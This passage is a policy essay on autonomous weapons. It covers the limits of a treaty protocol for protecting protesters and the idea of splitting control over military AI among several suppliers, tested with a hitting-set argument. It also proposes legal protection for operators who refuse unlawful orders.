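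Even a strong protocol might do little to protect protesters. Løvold reports that under the drafts, the protocol would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, and at one stage the drafts referred specifically to the law of war. Such a protocol could make armies more careful about whom their machines attack in battle and still contain nothing about the police.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate in another forum, as governments did in the 1990s when they banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. Human Rights Watch recommends a forum that decides by voting. A treaty made that way would probably have stronger rules and could cover policing, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

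### Dividing control over military AI

Other proposals concern who controls the machines. Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, the old practice of dividing armed force among rival organisations to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that such division helps only if no single group can block every way of regaining control.

Suppose a country has three ways to shut down a rogue machine force: the defence ministry can do it with supplier A, the courts with supplier B, and parliament with supplier C. Plotters who want to block all three must win over at least one participant in each, so they need three allies. But if all three suppliers need the same company's data centres to carry out a shutdown, the plotters need only that company. The test is the size of the smallest group that includes at least one participant from each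 method. Mathematicians call such a group a minimum hitting set.

Dividing control protects a country better against a coup than against its own united government. Deng drew his force from fourteen armies, and enough of them obeyed for the killing to go ahead. Splitting control among the ministry, the suppliers and the courts makes little difference if they all do what the ruler wants. It helps only if they are able to refuse and some of them are willing to.

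One modest step would be to give operators, technicians and suppliers the protection that the Basic Principles already give police officers who refuse an unlawful order. A dictator could ignore such a law, as he could ignore a ban on the weapons, so it would have to be in place while courts and parliaments could still enforce it. It would matter most in a country that was buying these machines for ordinary reasons, before anyone thought of using them on a crowd.
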